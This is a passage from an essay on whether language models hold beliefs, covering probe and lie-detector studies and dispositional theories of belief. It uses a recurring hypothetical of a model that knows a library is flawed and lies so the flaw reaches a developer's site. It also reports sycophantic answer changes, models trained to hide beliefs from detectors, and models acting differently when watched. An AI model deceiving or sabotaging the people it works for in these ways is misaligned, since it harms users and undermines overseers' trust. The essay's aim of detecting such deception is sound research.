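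Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, got much better transfer with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. A probe for any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.55) on two kinds of lie. One was flattery, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke this instruction. The failure on flattery is more worrying, since in the other case we wouldn't expect a good probe for truth to classify the true statements as lies.

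Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their tasks together, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that general and narrow truth directions exist side by side, whereas Azizian and colleagues conclude that truth directions depend on the task. This disagreement matters less for uniformity than it might seem, because in both studies a probe could do well across tasks if its training data included examples of each one. But Herrmann and Levinstein wanted uniformity so that we could read beliefs in new areas, and Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

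Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a similar limit. In tests on 31 models, lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lie. But every detector that used activations did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold beliefs they would not admit to. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Transfer also fails when a model has to work out whether a sentence is true. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain usable information about which statements were true. Their largest model had only 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do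 better.

### Use

The use standard requires that the model tends to use the pattern in a role appropriate for belief when it determines its output. This is stricter than the use condition in our definition of occurrent belief, which only required the pattern to contribute to the output. The standard exists because beliefs guide action. But a pattern can guide the output without being a belief, as the count of characters in a line seemed to do when Claude was breaking lines, so use isn't sufficient either.

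Researchers test for use by changing the pattern and checking whether the output changes as it should. This is easy for grammar. If you change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". It is harder for beliefs, because the right change depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model both to inform people and to deceive them, but the resulting text will be quite different in each case.

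Marks and Tegmark avoided this difficulty by giving the model a task where the right change is obvious. Their prompt contained two statements about Spanish vocabulary labeled TRUE and FALSE, then a new statement and the words "This statement is:". They found a truth direction using sentences about cities, so it had to carry over to a new subject. They subtracted the average vector for false sentences from the average for true ones, a method they call mass-mean probing. They then added the direction to the activations for false Spanish statements and subtracted it for true ones.

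Let $D$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements, and let $D^{*}$ be its value after the intervention. For false statements, the size of the effect is

$$\frac{D^{*}_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The formula for true statements is the same with the roles reversed. The effects on two Llama 2 models were as follows.

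| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sentences and their negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| The same sentences, ordinary logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The large effects in the top row are good evidence that the model uses something along this direction to label statements true or false. In the smaller model, logistic regression found a direction with much less effect, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. So a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of whether the model uses what the probe detects.

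The bottom row is a reason for caution. Marks and Tegmark got that direction from text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. The direction still changed many of the answers. This may be because true statements about Spanish vocabulary are also much more probable as text, but Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain the effect. They also acknowledge that their simple facts can't distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed.

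The direction that is best for reading truth across subjects may not be the one the model relies on, so a direction could do well on uniformity but poorly on use. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along several truth directions while it answered factual questions. On average, the narrow directions slightly increased its preference for the right answer over a wrong one, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and the general direction may have done badly because it mixed facts with flattery.

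Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest one reason a model trained only to predict text might keep track of truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model can better predict what comes next if it distinguishes true statements from false ones in the preceding text. They trained a very small network on data with this property. It first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false. If larger models learn truth in the same way, they may tag sentences as true or false even when nobody asks about them, but only sentences that are in the text.

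### Probing provokes the state it reads

Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to scanning the brain of someone who is contemplating a claim. The comparison is good because, in a normal probe test, the researcher gives the model the claim. If the probe then reads "true" for "The city of Paris is in France", the model has probably judged that Paris is in France. That judgment is an occurrent state, but the test prompted it. The researcher therefore learns how the model responds to the claim, but not whether it was making that judgment before the test.

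In the earlier example of the model that recommended a flawed software library, an overseer could feed the model the sentence "This library has a known security flaw" and find that a probe classifies it as true. If the probe is good, this shows that the model can recognise the flaw without reasoning at length. It doesn't show whether information about the flaw was active while the model wrote its recommendation or stayed in the weights the whole time.

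The tests for accuracy, coherence and uniformity measure occurrent states, but together they mainly support a claim about a disposition. If the probe also reads "true" for several paraphrases of the sentence and "false" for its negation, we have reason to think that the model would judge the library to be flawed whenever the subject came up. Coherence in particular is a property of many forward passes, because researchers normally run each sentence through the network separately. A disposition to judge is only part of a dispositional belief, which also requires the model to act on the proposition.

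How researchers present a sentence also affects the truth direction they find. Poulis and colleagues compared giving the model a bare sentence with putting "Is the following correct?" in front of it. For simple facts about cities, the two truth directions were almost at right angles in Llama 3.1 8B, while several differently worded questions gave directions similar to one another. This suggests that a model is in a somewhat different state when it is asked to judge a sentence than when it merely reads one.

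The angles alone would be weak evidence for this. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two probes doesn't reliably predict whether one can replace the other, because activations hardly vary along most of their thousands of dimensions. But Poulis and colleagues also tested transfer directly, and in some layers, probes trained on bare sentences did far worse when the question was added. If one short question can change the results so much, we shouldn't assume that the same probe would detect the proposition while the model is writing code and the sentence doesn't appear in the text.

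Marks and Tegmark's experiment tests for use, but it has the same limitation. Their prompt asks the model to judge the same statement whose activations they changed. The result shows that the model uses its judgment of a statement to answer a question about that statement, but not that it would have used the same fact to do something else.

### What a test of live use would need

Herrmann and Levinstein give a hypothetical example closer to ordinary work. The prompt tells the model that you are leaving the house in the rain and don't want to get wet, and asks whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model with normal beliefs will choose the umbrella. Suppose a researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model switches to the newspaper because it offers at least some protection, this is evidence that the model was using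 its belief about umbrellas.

The prompt doesn't state the relevant fact or ask about it, so this would test the library case much better than a request for a verdict would. But the example skips a difficult step. Probes usually read the vector at the end of a sentence, and this prompt doesn't contain the sentence about umbrellas. The researcher would first have to find where the model represents that umbrellas keep people dry, if it does so at all while processing the prompt. The token "umbrella" and the point where the answer begins are natural places to look.

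The researcher would then have to change the model's belief about that proposition and nothing else. Pushing towards falsity along a general truth direction might also make the model treat "it is raining" as false. The model would then have no reason to choose an umbrella, even if it still believed that umbrellas keep people dry.

The model might also pick the umbrella only because "rain" and "umbrella" often occur together. To rule this out, we could run the same intervention on a second prompt where you want to get wet. If the intervention only weakens an association between words, it should make the umbrella less likely in both prompts. If it removes the belief that umbrellas keep people dry, it should make the umbrella less likely in the original prompt but more likely in the second, because there is no longer a reason to avoid it.

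The experiment in which researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude has some of these features, because the prompt named neither animal. But replacing one animal with another is easier than making a model treat a proposition as false. In the library example, while the model writes its recommendation, the researcher would have to find the proposition that the library is flawed, switch it to false, and see whether the recommendation changes. If the researcher found nothing to switch, the proposition might have been inactive, or the model might have represented it in a form the method can't detect.

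### Belief and acceptance

Suppose a pattern passes all of these tests. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that it might still not be a belief. It could instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, in which you rely on a proposition when you decide what to do, whether or not you believe it. For example, a builder might schedule her week as if the bricks will arrive late, although she thinks they will probably be on time. (This differs from the acceptance condition in our definition of occurrent belief, which requires the model to treat the proposition as true.)

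Acceptances guide action, can concern any subject and have to be reasonably consistent with each other, so they can do well on the same standards as beliefs. Philosophers distinguish the two by saying that a belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas an acceptance depends on what is at stake. If a late delivery would cost the builder nothing, she might stop planning for one without changing her opinion about the bricks. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that it would be a research project in itself to design a dataset for training one that could.

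*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character. A model playing a conspiracy theorist has to rely on the conspiracy theory to write its next line, so a probe that outputs "true" at that point may be detecting this reliance. It may also be detecting another concept that correlated with truth in the probe's training data, which von Klinski and colleagues think is a general weakness of such probes.

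Friedman and Duede propose instead to study behavior across many contexts, varying a model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They borrow the idea from neuroscience, where it has helped uncover mechanisms inside the brain. For example, some fish find their way by producing weak electric fields. Researchers had studied these fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body, but they realized that prey produce much narrower signals only when they watched the fish hunt. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

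We could apply this to the library by asking the same model to write code for a weekend project and for a hospital's records. If the model treats the library as safe for the weekend project but not for the hospital, without any new evidence, this looks like acceptance. But a person who believes a library is safe might still check it before using it in a hospital. So it would help to ask the model, in each context, how likely the library is to have a flaw, as well as which library to use.

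Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behavior alone can reveal stable beliefs in a model. One of their reasons, that models don't plan far ahead and have no robust way to affect the world, now looks dated. Friedman and Duede describe models that run code and send emails, which gives researchers much more behavior to study. But Herrmann and Levinstein's point about aims still stands. A model that recommends the library in both contexts might believe the library is safe, or it might believe the library is flawed and want the flaw in the developer's website. Friedman and Duede also note that a model's reports about what it is doing are often misleading, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

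Friedman and Duede don't object to also looking inside models, and the two approaches can be combined. An overseer could run a probe on the model's activations during both coding tasks. Suppose the probe shows that the model represents the library as flawed both times, but the model recommends it for the weekend project and rejects it for the hospital. This would suggest that, for the weekend project, the model relied on the library being safe without believing that it was. The overseer would need a probe that works while the model writes code, though, and the evidence so far doesn't show that we have one.

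## Dispositional belief as a pattern of affirming, inferring and acting

A dispositionalist wouldn't worry much that the overseer lacks a probe. If believing that a library is flawed consists in having a pattern of dispositions, then what the model would say, infer and do settles whether it has the belief. A probe could provide evidence about those dispositions, but its reading alone wouldn't settle the matter. Dispositionalists disagree, though, about which dispositions matter and how many a believer needs.

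### Acting as if it were true

The simplest versions of the theory mention only action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote one by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in *AI Wellbeing*, in which believing that P means being disposed to do things that would tend to get you what you want in a world where P and your other beliefs were true. For example, if Sydney wants a beer, her disposition to walk to the fridge is part of believing that there is beer in it, because walking there would get her one if there were. This holds even if the fridge turns out to be empty.

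Stalnaker similarly defines desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true. We therefore cannot infer a belief from a single action. If Sydney walks past the fridge, she may believe it has no beer, or she may not want one. If she then goes out and buys beer, the first explanation looks more likely.

Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a similar formula, in which a person who believes that P is disposed to act as if P were the case, given her desires, needs and circumstances. Neither formula treats speech differently from other actions. Telling a guest that there is beer in the fridge is one of the things Sydney might do to get what she wants. Our definition is stricter because it requires a system to affirm a proposition as well as act on it.

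Formulas like these are easy to satisfy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on these theories, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs, as long as it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Anyone who finds this too generous will want belief to require more dispositions.

### Schwitzgebel's stereotypes

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, asks for a much wider range. He starts from the idea of a stereotype, which is a cluster of properties that we tend to associate with something. Tigers stereotypically have stripes and four legs, but a white tiger or a three-legged one is still a tiger. Each belief has a stereotype too, and its elements are dispositions. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, they include:

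- behavioral dispositions, such as offering beer to a thirsty guest
- cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house
- phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer in the fridge.

On this account, believing something means matching the stereotype for that belief closely enough and in the right respects. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even feeling complete agreement isn't enough, since people sometimes agree with sentences they don't really understand.

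These dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe knows there is beer in his fridge but is stingy with it, so he offers his guest none and perhaps denies that he has any. This doesn't count against his having the belief, nor would staying silent because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions. They tend to affect a limited range of situations, so once the guest has left, Joe will act like anyone else who knows he has beer. But if Joe understands the question and denies having beer with no reason to lie, we would expect him to act in other ways that don't fit the belief, perhaps by going out to buy more. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can turn this into an exact rule. He thinks we rely on the same kind of practised judgment when we decide which exceptions a scientific generalization allows.

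Some people match only part of a stereotype without any excuse. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But when she speaks Spanish, she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. It seems fine to say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Madrid. Schwitzgebel thinks that Ellen is in between believing and not believing, and that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

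In-between belief is different from low confidence. Someone who is 60% sure of the rule would hesitate whenever it came up, but Ellen confidently states the rule in one situation and confidently breaks it in another.

Schwitzgebel also describes a common pattern in which people agree with P when asked "P, yes or no?" but can't produce P in answer to an open question, or don't act on it without a reminder. He is like this about the surnames of many people he knew at college. A model that names a library's flaw when asked, but otherwise recommends the library without a warning, fits the pattern well. He would probably say that the model is in between believing and not believing that the library is flawed. We could then ask, more usefully, how much of a reminder the model needs.

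### When a sincere judgment doesn't become a belief

If belief is a broad pattern of dispositions, a person can sincerely judge that something is true and still not fully believe it. The main example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008) is Juliet, a white philosophy professor. She has studied the evidence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent, and she argues for this with conviction whenever it comes up. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She feels more surprise when one of them makes an insightful comment than when a white or Asian student does, and her bias affects how she grades. She may know this about herself and be trying to change.

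Juliet is sincere, and she makes the same judgment each time she considers the question. Schwitzgebel thinks her dispositions are divided, so it isn't quite right to say either that she believes in racial equality or that she doesn't. He also avoids the phrase "occurrent belief", because a judgment can occur in someone who lacks the corresponding belief. Similarly, we don't call the breaking of a vase "occurrent fragility", because things that aren't fragile can break too. In our terms, Juliet has an occurrent belief without clearly having the dispositional one.

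Other philosophers have given almost every other possible answer about cases like Juliet's:

| Philosopher | What Juliet believes |
|---|---|
| Aaron Zimmerman | That the races are equally intelligent; something less than belief causes her biased reactions |
| Tamar Gendler | The same, but she also has a contrary "alief", a habitual and automatic response |
| David Hunter | That they are not equally intelligent, though she wishes she didn't believe this |
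| Brie Gertler | Both |
| Darrell Rowbottom | First one and then the other, depending on the situation |

Rowbottom's answer is hard to apply when Juliet is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. It is also hard to apply when she notices a biased reaction and corrects for it, since she is then reacting one way and judging the other. Schwitzgebel thinks we would understand Gertler's answer only after someone explained in which respects Juliet acts as if the races were equal, and that explanation would already give us the in-between answer.

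Gendler has a better argument. She says that beliefs should change with the evidence, and Juliet's stated view does this while her habits don't. Schwitzgebel replies that the contrast is less sharp. When he starts parking in a different lot, he soon turns the correct way out of his office without thinking, so habits also respond to facts. And Juliet's politics may strongly influence her stated view.

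I find Zimmerman's objection harder to answer. Juliet isn't ignorant of the fact that the races are equally intelligent, and more arguments wouldn't help her, so it is odd to deny that she believes it. Schwitzgebel accepts that this counts against his view. He suggests that Juliet knows this fact without quite believing it, because knowledge may be a capacity to respond correctly, whereas belief is a tendency to do so. This is a minority view. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes the principle that knowing implies believing as almost universally accepted.

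Schwitzgebel's own argument is practical. If we treat our sincere judgments as our beliefs, we will tend to assume that we live by them, and we often don't. For example, he says he values family over work, but he leaves early for the office and comes home late. A language model could show a similar mismatch between what it says and what it does. It could say, whenever asked, that applicants' names should not affect hiring, but rank CVs with certain names lower. An overseer who only asked for its opinion would learn what it judges, but might badly mispredict how it ranks applicants.

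### Belief with an asterisk

A dispositionalist needs a way to apply this to a system that may have no experiences. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, holds that whether someone believes something depends only on "surface" facts, which are facts about actual and potential behavior and conscious experience, and about cognitive states that we can ultimately explain in terms of those two. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who acts and reacts like an extravert, and a discovery about her neurons wouldn't change this.

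In support, Schwitzgebel imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both refuse to wear plaid dungarees and privately think less of people who do. Their minds work very differently inside, so we decide to say that Trina "believes" dungarees are hideous while Jordan "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a third word for what they have in common, because that is what we need to know before buying either of them a birthday present. He thinks "belief" already is that word, or should be.

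To set the question of consciousness aside, he defines belief*, with an asterisk, which requires only behavioral dispositions and cognitive ones that we can explain through behavior. A language model believes* that P if:

1. it consistently affirms P when someone asks directly
2. it often affirms P when P is relevant to something else it is writing
3. it rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies something that obviously follows from P
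4. it commonly draws conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is about to write
5. these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and changed its answer to cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. Schwitzgebel concluded that these models didn't have beliefs* about such matters, though they probably did believe* that Paris is the capital of France. Both models are now old, and he expected the situation to change fast, but his examples still illustrate how the same model can have beliefs* about some subjects and only unstable answers about others.

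Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reach a similar view through interpretationism, the theory that having beliefs, desires and intentions is just behaving in ways that such states would explain well. They judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how many situations it covers, and how easy it is to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy but predicts almost nothing else. Saying that someone bought coffee because she wanted some, and believed that buying it was the best way to get it, also predicts that she won't want more after her fourth cup. Atomic physics might predict her behavior more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

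Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then says that Lu reads French, teaches students and holds office hours. We could explain this from the model's weights and training data, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. This explanation can still be useful if the model makes some errors. If it makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we might still predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, we could no longer use the belief to predict them, and an interpretationist would have to stop attributing it to the model.

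In practice, dispositionalists and interpretationists look at much the same evidence. But dispositionalists take the pattern of dispositions to be the belief, while interpretationists also ask whether attributing a belief explains the pattern better than the alternatives do.

### What counts as an action

Much of the evidence so far is verbal, but both Stalnaker's formula and our definition require action. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), treat whether language models have robust dispositions to act as the main open question, and find the evidence inconclusive. They do think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world. For example, Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and probes could then read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or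 empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

One reason to doubt that a plain language model has beliefs is that it only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite bargaining experiments by Mei and colleagues, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. After ChatGPT-3 had played the responder, it tended to make higher offers as the proposer. This is suggestive, but making a slightly higher offer is much simpler than carrying out a complex plan.

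If a chatbot's actions are all text, we need a way to distinguish acting on a proposition from affirming it. A reasonable test is whether the text does something other than state the proposition, and would have been different if the model had taken the proposition to be false. A model that writes "This library has a known flaw" affirms that the library is flawed. It acts on that proposition if it recommends a different library or adds code that switches off the vulnerable feature. Asking the developer where the uploaded files come from also counts as acting on it, if the model asks only because of the flaw.

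An agent with tools is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands and returns the results, so its text can install a package, change a file or send a message. If an agent wrongly takes a settings file to be in a certain folder, it will try to open the file there, get an error, and then either search elsewhere or keep trying the same folder. Schwitzgebel describes a similar test for a robot that assists nurses. Someone secretly moves the pills, and the robot rolls to the drawer where it left them. We would naturally explain this by saying the robot thinks the pills are still there, especially if it then asks whether anybody has moved them.

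The older complaint that models show too little behavior to have beliefs is therefore much weaker than it was. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a large task into parts, write and correct code across many files, run tests, and change their approach when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. But they give three reasons for caution:

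1. The agent's goals come from a user's instructions.
2. Each session starts without any memory of earlier ones, so the agent doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs.
3. Training may have left the agent with a patchwork of competing tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt, as the philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued.

The first reason seems weak to me. A plumber who fixes a tap because a customer asked her to still has beliefs about the tap, and Stalnaker's formula doesn't depend on where a desire came from. The second applies only to some agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023, which lived in a simulated town and kept a written record of what they observed. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, went around town inviting people and asking what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude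 that every viable theory of belief based on behavior alone, or on behavior and cognition, implies that such agents have beliefs.

The third reason, instability, is more serious. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, a wider range of behavior may only give us more inconsistency to explain. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the biggest threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. They don't claim that either reply is right, and call for more research on how consistent a model's behavior remains when the prompt changes.

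### A simple measure

We can make "how far it holds up" more exact. An elicitation condition is the circumstances in which we observe a model's answer or action, including the question, the task, any pressure on the model, and how long it has to reason. For each condition $c$, let $r_c$ be the rate at which the model responds as a believer in $p$ would. Then give each condition a weight $w_c$ according to how much it matters, with the weights adding up to one. The strength of the disposition is the weighted average:

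$$D(p) = \sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

Suppose we test whether a model believes that a certain library has a security flaw. When we ask directly, it names the flaw in 98% of runs. When we ask it to write code that opens uploaded documents, it avoids the library or gives a warning in 70% of runs. When a user insists that the library is fine, it sticks to its answer in only 20% of runs. These numbers and the two sets of weights below are invented.

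| Elicitation condition | Rate | First weights | Product | Second weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.588 | 0.2 | 0.196 |
| Related task | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.3 | 0.210 |
| Under challenge | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Total | | 1.0 | **0.818** | 1.0 | **0.506** |

The first set of weights might suit someone who wants to use the model as a reference book, and the second might suit someone whose customers often argue with it. If both people require a score of at least 0.8 to say that a model believes something, they will disagree about whether this model does, even though they agree about how it behaves. Other weights could give any score from 0.20 to 0.98.

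Weighting every condition equally doesn't avoid the problem, because a test with many similar questions still gives more weight to one kind of condition, even if nobody intended it. Here, equal weights would give a score of 0.627. If we added four rewordings of the direct question, each with a rate of 0.98, and weighted all seven conditions equally, the score would rise to 0.829.

We also have to decide how a believer would respond to the challenge. If the user links to a notice that the developers have repaired the flaw, a believer should change her mind, and Schwitzgebel's fifth condition for belief* allows for this. If the user just repeats that the library is fine, a believer should probably stand firm. If the model gives in only to please the user, we might excuse it, as we excused Joe. If we leave out the challenge and rescale the other weights, we get 0.887 with the first set and 0.812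 with the second, so the two people would now agree that the model believes the library is flawed.

A single score can also hide in-between belief. A model that guessed every time whether the library was flawed would also score about 0.5. Our model is much more like Ellen than like someone guessing, but we can see this only from the separate rates, not from their average. The same problem affects measures of a model's confidence. Hofweber and colleagues propose reading the strength of a model's belief from the probabilities it gives to the next token. After a direct question, those probabilities might show that the model is very sure the library is flawed, but we still wouldn't know what it would do when writing code.

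For these reasons, it is better to report the rates themselves and say which weights we used and why. Schwitzgebel has a similar view of people. Suppose a child remembers reading that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees or warriors. We might say she believes it if we are predicting her score on a quiz about dates, and hesitate otherwise. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but the best short description of it depends on what we want to know. Similarly, the rates describe the model, and how we weight them depends on why we are asking.

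### A liar who knows the truth

The standard objection to defining belief by behavior is that people can hide what they believe. Suppose a model has the information that the library is flawed, wants the developer's website to have the flaw, and says that the library is safe. The model surely believes that the library is flawed, but it fails the first part of our definition because it doesn't affirm this.

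Schwitzgebel would excuse the denial, because a decision to lie is one of the standard excusing conditions. Stalnaker's formula works even better here, because under it the lie is evidence of the belief. Persuading the developer to install the library gets a flaw into the website only if the library is flawed, so the lie would satisfy the model's desires in a world where the library is flawed, as the formula requires. Reliable affirmation in our definition therefore has to mean affirming when the system has no reason to hide what it believes.

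But we could use this excuse too freely. If we count every wrong answer as a lie, no behavior could ever show that a model lacks a belief, and Schwitzgebel suggests rejecting any excuse that would make a generalization useless in this way. Suggesting that unstable models are lying to please their users runs this risk. To support that suggestion, we would need to show that the false answers serve that goal, for example by appearing only when the user has expressed an opinion.

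If a liar would never give itself away in any situation, Schwitzgebel can still appeal to what it silently thinks and infers. Someone who counts only outward behavior can't, but can reply that liars lie for a reason, so there should be some situation in which what they really believe affects what they do. For example, a model that wants the flaw in the website might choose a different library for a system it wants to protect. But such situations may be rare or hard to create, which is a problem for an overseer.

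### A table with all the right answers

A lookup table is a list that pairs each input with an output. Suppose one pairs a million questions about software with their correct answers. It would do extremely well on direct questions, but few people would say that it believes anything. Hofweber and colleagues similarly point out that a dictionary carries information about the world but doesn't know anything, and that we can learn from tracks in the snow what wildlife has passed, though the snow doesn't know it.

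A dispositionalist can agree, because these things lack most of the relevant dispositions. The table can't draw a conclusion that nobody wrote down, and it has no entry for the developer's particular website. On our measure, it would score close to 1 on direct questions and close to 0 on related tasks. Lederman and Mahowald treat ELIZA, an early chatbot, similarly. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, the hypothesis that it is a lookup table would explain its behavior better than the hypothesis that it has beliefs, because the lookup-table hypothesis would also predict its mistakes.

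The harder case is a table so large that it contains a suitable reply to every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible inputs of just 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Nobody could build such a table, but a philosopher can still ask whether it would have beliefs. Schwitzgebel considers a figure of solid balsa wood that would always act exactly like someone who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous. He says that, according to theories based only on behavior, it would have that belief, and the same would go for the table. Some people will think this refutes those theories. Defenders of the theories can reply that our intuitions come from tables and pieces of wood that don't behave this way.

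Real language models memorize some of their training data, but they are not tables of this kind. We can find out how much a model relies on memorization by testing it on cases that the data left out. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and researchers trained a network only on games that began with one of three of these. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it played equally well in games that began with the fourth. An overseer could similarly ask a model to write code for a project so unusual that the model is unlikely to have seen a ready-made answer.

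### A system without feelings

On Schwitzgebel's account, a system that has no conscious experiences lacks one class of the dispositions that make up belief. It could at best be an in-between case of believing, however well it spoke and acted. He includes these dispositions because we care what our friends inwardly think and feel as well as what they do. If a friend said she loved our new dungarees while silently recoiling from them, we would want our description of her beliefs to reflect the recoil.

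Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer what they call narrow dispositionalism, which leaves out phenomenal dispositions. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs without being sure whether they were conscious. They also point out that most theories of belief don't require accompanying experience. I think the alien example is persuasive, because we would use the aliens' beliefs to predict what they did long before anyone had settled what their inner lives were like.

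This disagreement matters little for our purposes. Schwitzgebel agrees that it will be useful to talk about what robots and language models believe*, and he expects people to forget the asterisk. To predict whether an agent will install a flawed library, a developer needs to know what the agent would say, infer and do, and belief* covers all of these.

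## Beliefs already held and answers a model could work out

A dispositional standard counts what a model would say and infer, and neither has an obvious limit. Chalmers remarks that a system that believes a proposition *p* arguably has a dispositional belief in *p*-or-*q* for every *q*. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France would then also dispositionally believe that Paris is the capital of France or the moon is a balloon. This is a problem for what he calls thought logging, which would record all the relevant propositional attitudes in an AI system over time, because nobody could complete a log with infinitely many entries. He suggests restricting the log to occurrent attitudes, keeping only the most significant ones, or letting people search for the ones they want.

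Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, define dispositional belief as information available to the mind for endorsement. They accept that a normal person may well have infinitely many such beliefs at any moment, but only a handful of occurrent ones. This seems harmless for beliefs of the form *p*-or-*q*. Someone who acts sensibly on the belief that Paris is the capital of France already does everything that believing "Paris is the capital of France or *q*" would require, so attributing the second belief to her doesn't change any prediction about her.

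Saying that a model believes whatever it would affirm when asked is more problematic when the answer takes work to reach. Given enough time, a model that can do arithmetic could find the thousandth prime number and solve many problems that nobody has ever set. By this standard, it already believes all of those answers.

One objection to Chalmers's account is that it ignores the amount and kind of computation needed to turn a dispositional attitude into an occurrent one. Suppose one network stores *p*-or-*q* as a separate item, while another looks up *p* and then applies a general procedure for "or". A log of dispositional beliefs would have the same entry for both. If someone edited the weights to remove *p*, the second network would stop affirming *p*-or-*q*, but the first would not. A dispositionalist can reply that what a system would do after such an edit is not part of what it believes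 now, just as a person's beliefs don't depend on what she would say after brain surgery. The reply is fair, but it doesn't cover cases where the networks behave differently even without the edit, such as when one needs an hour to reach the conclusion.

### Dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe

*Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), by the philosopher Robert Audi, distinguishes beliefs that a person already has and only needs to retrieve from those she would form only on considering the question. Most adults have believed since childhood that 7 + 5 = 12, but few believe that 17 × 23 = 391, though many would if they worked it out.

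A language model could arrive at 391 in at least three ways:

- It might have memorized the product. If "17 × 23 = 391" appeared often enough in the training text, the model could recall it in the same way as the capital of France.
- It might compute the product within a forward pass. For example, one part of the network could estimate the rough size of the answer while another worked out that it must end in 1, because 7 × 3 = 21.
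- It might reason in writing. It could write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, and then add them.

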